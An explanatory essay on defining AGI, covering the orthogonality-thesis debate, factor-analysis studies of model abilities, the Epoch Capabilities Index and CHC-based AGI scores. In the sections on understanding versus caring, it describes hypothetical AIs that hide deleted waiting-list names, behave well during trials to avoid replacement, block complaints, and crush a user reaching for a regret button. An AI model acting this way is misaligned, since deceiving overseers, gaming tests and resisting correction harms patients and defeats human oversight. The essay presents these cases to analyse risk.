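The thesis is partly true by definition, since Bostrom leaves the choice of final goals out of his definition of intelligence. It is also only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for moving from this claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The criticism is fair against anyone who cites the thesis alone as evidence of danger, because showing that an intelligent AI could be hostile doesn't show how likely that is.

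### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse defenders of the thesis of a different slide. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
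3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They argue that the first premise is about *general* intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which sounds like more of the intelligence humans have. The second premise is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument doesn't work.

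One response is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part, and the rest of a system's general intelligence might still affect its goals.

They then argue that if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide it was a waste of a life. A system better than people at everything should be able to do the same.

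If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful instead. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it isn't dangerous, because it has no model of the world beyond the board. For such a program to become dangerous, its reasoning would have to extend beyond the game, for example to the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which problem to solve and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that can think like the general would not also question its own goal. According to the standard argument, a vastly improved Go program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider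 it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that the Go program could consider whether other things matter more than Go, but he distinguishes considering a statement from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

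He also explains why reflection would rarely change a final goal. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless a paperclip-maximising AI adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. Switching would then produce more paperclips. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals. But in both cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one.

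This reply assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal and judge everything by it, which is close to what Müller and Cannon dispute. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" here. He accepts that his reasoning mostly fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI might have moral reasons to convert everything, including us, into whatever matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

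Müller and Cannon are right that, as they state it, the argument has a gap, because a fact about instrumental intelligence might not hold for a system that has other abilities too. But defenders can fill the gap fairly easily, since a system could escape human control by being effective in a wide range of situations, whether or not it had everything else that people mean by intelligence. The distinction between the Go program's thoughts isn't arbitrary either. Being turned off changes how many games it wins, but thinking that other things matter more than Go doesn't, so a program that chose its actions by expected wins could think this and carry on as before.

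The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people have many goals at once. Someone may give up counting sand because they also want friends, comfort and respect. A system with a single goal would have no other goals to correct it, though a system trained to balance many goals might. The repaired argument therefore shows that a highly effective AI with a terrible goal is possible, but not how likely it is. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

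The dispute also affects what "human-level" should include. Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, argues that a system is not generally intelligent unless it can re-examine the goals it has been given. By that definition, an AI that could outwit everyone on Earth but never questioned its goal of making paperclips would not count as AGI, though it would be just as dangerous.

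### The objection that a brilliant system would not misread an instruction

Many stories about dangerous AI seem to involve an instruction taken too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero.

The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an adapted extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He says they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire people's brains but too stupid to understand a request. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, and that a robot told to "kill the light" would pull out a pistol and shoot it only in a television comedy. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*,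 he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that intelligence can't be separated from common sense and values. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she uses Russell's climate example to argue that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals along with its intelligence, through life in human society. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she applies this to the orthogonality thesis. She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligent machine that has no goals of its own and waits for people to insert some.

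Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, claims to find a logical contradiction in these stories. The nanny is an AI whose job is to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that this isn't what they meant. Loosemore argues that any intelligent system would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and that a protest from its programmers is evidence of a mistake. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.

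Loosemore thinks people find the nanny believable because they imagine AI as a logic engine with an explicitly stated goal. He contrasts this with systems that settle on an answer by balancing many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do. He expects such systems to take much more context into account.

### The reply that understanding is not caring

The standard reply is that an AI can understand what someone wants without wanting it too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* refers to this reply by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

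Suppose that the developers of the hospital's agent want patients treated sooner, but they train it by rewarding it whenever the number of names on the list falls, and it ends up with a lower number as its goal. As it becomes more intelligent, it comes to understand exactly what the developers wanted, and it can predict that they will be horrified if it deletes names. But this prediction affects its plans only if their reaction would affect the number of names. It might give the agent a reason to hide the deletions, for example.

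The developers could not avoid this simply by telling the system to do what they meant, because they would have to turn that instruction into a goal while the system was still too simple to understand it. By the time it could explain their mistake, it would already have the wrong goal and no reason to replace it.

Safeguards can go wrong in a similar way. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a wish-granting machine with a regret button. The machine makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes them before they can press it. The hospital's agent could likewise minimise complaints by blocking the complaints line.

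This reply works well against Pinker, because he accepts the distinction it relies on. Earlier in the same extract, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses this to argue that an intelligent machine need not want power, but it also implies that an intelligent machine need not want what we want. He also dismisses the question of when AI will exceed human-level intelligence as nonsensical, and describes intelligence as a collection of separate gadgets for different problems. If so, a machine could have an excellent gadget for rewiring brains and a poor one for interpreting requests.

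Pinker adds that engineers would test a system before giving it control. Testing would catch an agent that deleted names during its trial month, but it might miss one that behaved well during the trial because it predicted that the hospital would otherwise replace it.

Mitchell's objection is harder to answer, because she doubts that a general intelligence could know what matters to people without caring about it. Her evidence comes from people, though, and some people do know without caring. A successful con artist has emotions, a sense of self and excellent social judgement, and uses them to defraud pensioners. A machine brought up in human society might therefore acquire goals that are humanlike but not good.

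Loosemore's argument has a different problem. An agent could doubt all its factual beliefs, including those about what the programmers meant, without doubting its goal, because a goal isn't a factual claim that evidence could refute. The nanny can agree that its programmers meant something else and continue with the drips without contradicting itself, so Loosemore has no good grounds for predicting that even the worst-designed logic engine would redesign itself to be safe.

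But this answer assumes that the system's goal is separate from what it learns. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), whom Loosemore criticises, make a version of this assumption explicit in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, where they have in mind an AI with a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each possible state of affairs. Developers could instead aim for a nanny whose goal is to do whatever its programmers meant. The programmers' protests would then be evidence about what it should do, and it would stop. The answer therefore shows that an AI could understand people and still not care what they want, but not that every design would lead to this.

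Today's language models resemble Loosemore's second kind of system more than his first, since they are neural networks and nobody writes their goals as a formula. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that their training on human writing requires them to learn very early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether prominent pessimists should be more hopeful because OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well. This behaviour is a good reason to worry less about simple misreadings, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do when nobody was checking.

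The objection therefore works against stories in which an AI misunderstands its instructions, and people often tell the paperclip story that way. In the version that *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* criticises, John asks an AI named Mary to get as many paperclips as she can, and she takes him literally. In Bostrom's version, making paperclips is the AI's final goal, so it has no instruction to misread.

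### Five ways to go wrong about a goal

An AI system can go wrong about a goal in several ways that look the same from outside. Suppose the hospital tells its agent to shorten the waiting list, meaning that patients should have their operations sooner. A week later, 400 names have disappeared from the list, and none of those patients has had an operation. There are at least five possible explanations:

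| What went wrong | Why the names disappeared | What would suggest this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its assigned goal | It thought the managers wanted it to clear out old records | It restores the names once someone explains the request |
| It understood the assigned goal but pursued another | It knew the managers wanted faster treatment, but its goal was a lower count | It explains the request correctly but deletes more names when nobody is checking |
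| It had a false belief about what it was pursuing | It believed it was speeding up treatment, but its choices followed the count | It sincerely predicts that it would never delete a sick patient's name, then deletes one |
| It chose bad means | It wanted faster treatment and moved the patients to a hospital that had no free surgeons | It switches to a better plan when someone suggests one |
| It had no definite goal | The instructions that day mentioned "clearing the backlog", and other wording would have led it to book extra operations | Its aim changes with small changes in wording |

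An agent with superhuman knowledge, including of language and how hospitals work, is unlikely to simply misread a hospital's managers. But an agent that knew more than any surgeon about surgery and little about managers could still misread them. This is a serious possibility for systems with uneven abilities.

Even an agent that knew everything about the managers might not get their goal right if they hadn't decided what they wanted. Suppose an operating theatre has a free day, which it could use for eight short operations or one long one. The short operations would reduce the average wait more, but the long one would help the patient who has waited longest. If the managers have never considered which matters more, there is no fact about which they meant, so a sensible agent would ask them.

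An agent with superhuman knowledge could understand its assigned goal and still pursue another. It can know what its managers want without sharing their goal, just as a chess player can know that her opponent wants to win. Even if Häggström's three moral conditions held, they would guarantee only that a sufficiently intelligent agent acted morally, which might not mean doing what the managers wanted.

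An agent could also know more about the world than any person does and still be wrong about its own goal. Bostrom suggests that people may let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Häggström assumes that a superintelligent AI would have clear insight into its goal, but an AI could know a lot about medicine or physics without having that insight. If developers reward the hospital's agent only for shortening the list, they give it no reason to describe its own motives accurately. How well current models know their own goals is an empirical question.

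An agent can make this kind of error only if its goal can differ from what it believes its goal is. Häggström takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve, which allows the two to differ. If a goal were instead whatever an agent sincerely believed it was pursuing, the agent could never be wrong about it.

As the comparison with the clerk showed, an agent can choose bad means and still have superhuman knowledge and perform many set tasks at a superhuman level. Bostrom accepts that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational about means in every domain. But an agent that regularly chose bad means would not be superhumanly effective at managing the list. A single failure is weak evidence that an agent chose badly, because a good plan can fail through bad luck.

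An agent with no definite goal could also know more than anyone, just as an encyclopedia contains knowledge without having any goals. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Mitchell writes that a large language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". It might still have a definite goal if it consistently pursued a user's. But if its aim changed whenever someone reworded the instructions, it might be superhuman at short tasks, where each instruction supplies a goal, and still have no single goal over a year of managing the waiting list. It could then do a great deal of harm without being wrong about what it was trying to do.

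## Statistical studies: one general ability or several

People are easier to rank than Systems A and B because human test scores share a general factor. Psychologists have studied this factor since 1904, and researchers now use the same statistical methods to look for a similar one in AI models.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests. The table gives the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

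| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Reading | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce such a table. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for reading, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles fit this table exactly. For example, vocabulary and reading should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

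Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. The shares here range from 36% for puzzles to 81% for vocabulary and average 57.5%. If arithmetic and puzzles correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.42, no set of four loadings would fit the correlations, and the analyst would need a second factor for whatever those two tests have in common.

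Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variance. It tends to give higher figures because it also counts variance that a test shares with no other test. On this table, its first component accounts for 67% of the variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What the general factor in people shows

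Human test scores show much the same pattern as the table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. The general factor, *g*, hardly depends on which tests psychologists use, since values from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It also predicts how well people do at school and at work. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the standard classification of human abilities, *g* sits above broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge.

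This is good evidence that people have something like an overall level, but it doesn't show that any single thing in the brain produces that level. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a large sample of small mental processes. Any two tests would then share some processes, so their scores would correlate even if all the processes were independent. Another theory is that developing one ability helps develop others, as reading helps a child learn history. Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. In Thomson's theory, the pattern arises without any such capacity.

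*g* describes only how people differ. Nearly every adult can hold a simple conversation, so this ability contributes little to *g*, although for decades no machine had it.

### Studies that treat models as test-takers

In an early study of language models' scores, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. Burnell later led the proposal to test ten cognitive faculties. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the 2023 study, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Models that were good at one of the three therefore tended to be good at the others, so there could still be a general factor above all three, as in people.

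In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in a much larger sample, along with a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They preferred to call the general factor "achievement" because, as Krakauer notes, they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

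Two studies from 2026 also found a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used well-known benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on this factor. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main result comes from the 19 models that had taken all five core tests.

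| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% by the largest factor | three, correlated with one another |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor | one general, one narrower |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% | one |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) | one |

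These results rule out what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as tests of the same kind.

Krakauer also looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the general factor and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but most of it follows from the calculation itself. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, as these do, what remains after the subtraction must add up to about zero for every model, which forces the average correlation to about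 −0.25. The more informative result is that competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number should summarise each model fairly well. But few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old models were never run on the new benchmarks, and new models score close to 100% on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

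They estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using one formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

- C is the capability of model m.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as C.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, with σ(0) equal to 50%.

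Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

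The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives a total of 264 models with scores. In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better estimates of uncertainty. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

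Epoch also publishes scores for particular domains:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra's mathematics score of 170 means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Astra leads Fable overall but trails it by three points in software, so a buyer who cares mostly about programming could reasonably rank Fable first. The overall gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in these scores. For example, Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a 90% interval from about 159 to 165.

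These differences are small compared with the progress on the index. Astra scores 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the domain scores in the table differ from the overall scores by only two to four points. Someone who weighted mathematics and software very differently from Epoch might reverse the order of Astra and Fable but would still put both far above GPT-5.

This is the best evidence that AI models have something like an overall level. The single number also predicts individual results well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explains 81% of the variance on average. Its capability estimates also track the length of the tasks models can complete, which is measured from separate data.

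Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the number isn't a complete description. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that a second component captured much of this pattern and named it "Claudiness". The number also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. The same problem changed the ranking of Systems A and B when a tester split learning in two.

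### Why the scores rise together

Cars built in 2020 are safer, faster and more reliable than cars built in 1950. A factor analysis of cars from both years would find a strong general factor of car quality because engineers improved all three traits over 70 years. Buyers choosing among cars built in the same year may have to give up some speed for better fuel economy.

AI models have a similar history. Later models are mostly better at everything, and Epoch warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer tested how much this matters by subtracting from each model's scores the scores predicted from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Models that beat the prediction in mathematics therefore usually beat it in programming too, so release dates explain only part of the factor.

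Model size may also explain part of the correlation between test scores. In Burnell's 2023 data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker link, with size accounting for 25% of the variance in their general factor. The correlation may also arise because models learn from overlapping internet text and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

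The index can still help a user predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, even if larger models are better at everything and "level" is shorthand for size and training. The reason abilities rise together matters when developers change their methods. If abilities rise together because developers improve everything at once, they may stop doing so once developers specialise.

Krakauer believes this has begun. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last figure comes from only four models, and he accepts that it can't confirm a second factor. Correlations also shrink when test-takers are close in ability, just as height predicts less about skill among professional basketball players than among the general public. When he analysed all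 the models together, the first component still explained more than 90% of the variance.

### Why a general factor can coexist with jaggedness

A factor found across models describes how they differ from one another. It doesn't show that any of them has a faculty of general intelligence, and it can miss important abilities. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, points out that an ability most models share, or most lack, explains none of the differences between them and so never appears as a factor.

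They go on to argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. The two findings are compatible if "jagged" means uneven compared with people. Suppose that three models take the tests of knowledge, planning and learning on which people score 50:

| | Knowledge | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 |
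| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 30 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 40 | 20 |

The models' scores on the three tests are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for 100% of the variance. Every weighting of the tests ranks Model 3 first, Model 2 second and Model 1 last. But all three models score above people on knowledge and below them on planning and learning, so whether Model 3 outperforms people overall depends on the weights.

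Real domain scores can hide a shared weakness in the same way. Epoch scales its mathematics and software scores to the same level as the overall index. If every model became much worse at software by the same amount, the software scores would hardly change. Astra's 164 in software therefore compares it with other models but doesn't show whether any of them is good at software by human standards. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

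### Whether people fit on a scale made for models

Suppose a school gives an arithmetic exam, written in French, to French and English pupils. The exam may rank the pupils within each group correctly. But an English pupil who is as good at arithmetic as a French one will probably score lower, because the questions are harder for the English pupil to read.

The exam lacks *measurement invariance*, the condition that test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. Psychologists often check for it with a simple model of each score:

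$$x = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

- x is the score on the test.
- η (eta) is the test-taker's ability.
- λ (lambda) is the number of points that the score rises for each extra point of ability.
- ν (nu) is the expected score when ability is zero.
- ε (epsilon) is everything else, including luck.

They check whether the same tests go together in both groups, and whether each test has the same λ and the same ν in both. Comparing the groups' average abilities requires all three to hold. Suppose that λ is 0.6 for all pupils, but ν is 20 for French pupils and 5 for English ones. A French pupil with an ability of 50 and an English pupil with an ability of 75 will then both have an expected score of 50, and the school will wrongly conclude that they are equally good at arithmetic.

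People and AI models could differ in the same way. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on Ho and colleagues' scale by entering groups of them as if they were models. When the lab used all the benchmarks, the average person ranked above experts with doctorates.

The scale rates a test as difficult when models score poorly on it, but people often find such tests easy. Three ordinary volunteers scored 100% on a visual physics test that had been hard for models, while online workers averaged 34.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects. If MMLU had a difficulty of 1 for models and the physics test a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 2, a score of 34.5% on MMLU would put the average person at 0.68 on the scale. The formula would then predict a score of 7% on the physics test, and no other position on the scale would come close to fitting both results.

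Missing data made the problem worse. Researchers had mostly given the easy tests to ordinary people and the hard ones to experts, and most groups had only two to four scores. When the Lab filled some gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above the average person, though the average person's score still seemed too high. The Lab thinks more data would probably fix this. More data could put the human groups in the right order, but it couldn't make one set of difficulties fit both people and models if different things are hard for each.

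Invariance isn't perfect among models either. Because of "Claudiness", a Claude model and a Gemini model with the same overall capability can have different expected scores on a coding test. These differences are small enough for one scale to work fairly well across models, but the average person's results on MMLU and the physics test are much too far apart to fit that scale.

For its main analysis, the Lab dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks and kept mostly technical and scientific ones, on which roughly the same things are difficult for people and models. The human groups then scored in the expected order: 0.55 for the average person, 2.54 for experts in the relevant field and 4.53 for the top performers. This allows a comparison, but only on the kinds of test the Lab kept. Because the Lab chose those tests partly for how well they fit a common scale, the results can't show that people and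 models share one in general.

Even on those tests, "human-level" can refer to a wide range of scores. The Lab estimates that the best models passed the average person in late 2022 and experts in 2025, and forecasts that they will reach the top performers around October 2027. People who agree on the tests, the scale and every score could therefore still disagree by about five years on when AI reaches human level, depending on whether they compare it with the average person or the top performers.

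## Ability profiles built from tests of human cognition

Researchers can compare people and AI models one ability at a time, even if no single scale fits both. They list the main abilities of the human mind, test a model on each, and report the results as a capability profile. Because a profile compares models with people, it can show a weakness that every model shares, which the Epoch Capabilities Index would not show.

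### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The best-known profile draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which arranges human abilities on three levels. The top level is the general factor, *g*. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, which people use to link a name to a face. According to *A Definition of AGI*, the model comes from more than a century of factor analysis, and almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

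The model separates fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill people gain through experience. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallised knowledge lasts longer. A woman of 70 may be slower at unfamiliar puzzles than she was at 25 but know far more history. This difference in how the two abilities age is a good reason to score them separately.

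### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the CHC model into ten domains worth ten points each. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
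| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
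| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and eight of the ten for working memory, which includes remembering pictures and voices. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing.

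These totals are less exact than they look. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions, so people grade a system by hand using the best tests available, and two graders may disagree. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* first reported GPT-5's score as 58%.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several newer models by then. The 57% score is therefore weak evidence of GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

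Some points are much harder to gain than others, so a score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 had covered 57% of the distance to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to deliver most of the missing points but think that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

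### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

A user might tell an assistant on Monday how to format a balance sheet and expect it to use the same format on Friday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned no points for this kind of memory. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and after that the model doesn't learn from its conversations.

Developers can partly make up for this by putting old conversations into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that masks a weakness. They argue that it is inefficient and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They object similarly to web search, which can stop a model from inventing facts but doesn't improve its recall of what it knows.

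The blog post *a bad definition of agi* asks why written reasoning doesn't count as a contortion too. A model that works through a problem in writing uses its skill with language to make up for weak logic. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 credit for answers produced in a mode that sometimes does this.

The objection is a good one, because expense doesn't distinguish an ability from a workaround. Burnell and colleagues suggest a fairer rule, giving people the same tools as the machine. If the assistant is allowed to consult saved notes, the person should have a notebook. Whether to allow notes at all depends on the purpose of the test. An employer cares whether the assistant uses the right format on Friday, wherever it keeps the instruction. A scientist who wants to know whether the model itself has learned anything must take the notes away. The score of zero is suitable for the scientist's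 purpose but may be too harsh for the employer's.

### Objections to equal weights

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, credits this definition with taking its domains from an existing theory. A company therefore can't call its model AGI after testing it only on the domains where it does well. But the decision to count each domain for 10% was a separate choice that CHC theory does not imply.

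Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that assigning equal weights is itself a strong claim. He points out that a slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He would give more weight to abilities that are closely related to *g* in people or that other abilities depend on. His example assigns 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to the two kinds of long-term memory, and 6% to speed.

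These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. Reynolds objects that equal weights give too high a score to a system with no lasting memory, but his own example reduces the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7% and increases the weights of mathematics, reading and writing, where GPT-5 has full marks. Weights based on how people differ need not penalise a machine for lacking an ability that nearly everyone has.

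Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets a strength cancel out a weakness. He uses a family of averages that can be more or less strict:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

- s is the system's score in one domain, and n is the number of domains.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more.

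For example, a system that scores 90 and 10 in two domains has an ordinary average of 50. It gets 30 at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, and 18 at p = −1. Fourati's final score is the average over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using the earlier total of 58%, he scores GPT-5 at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%.

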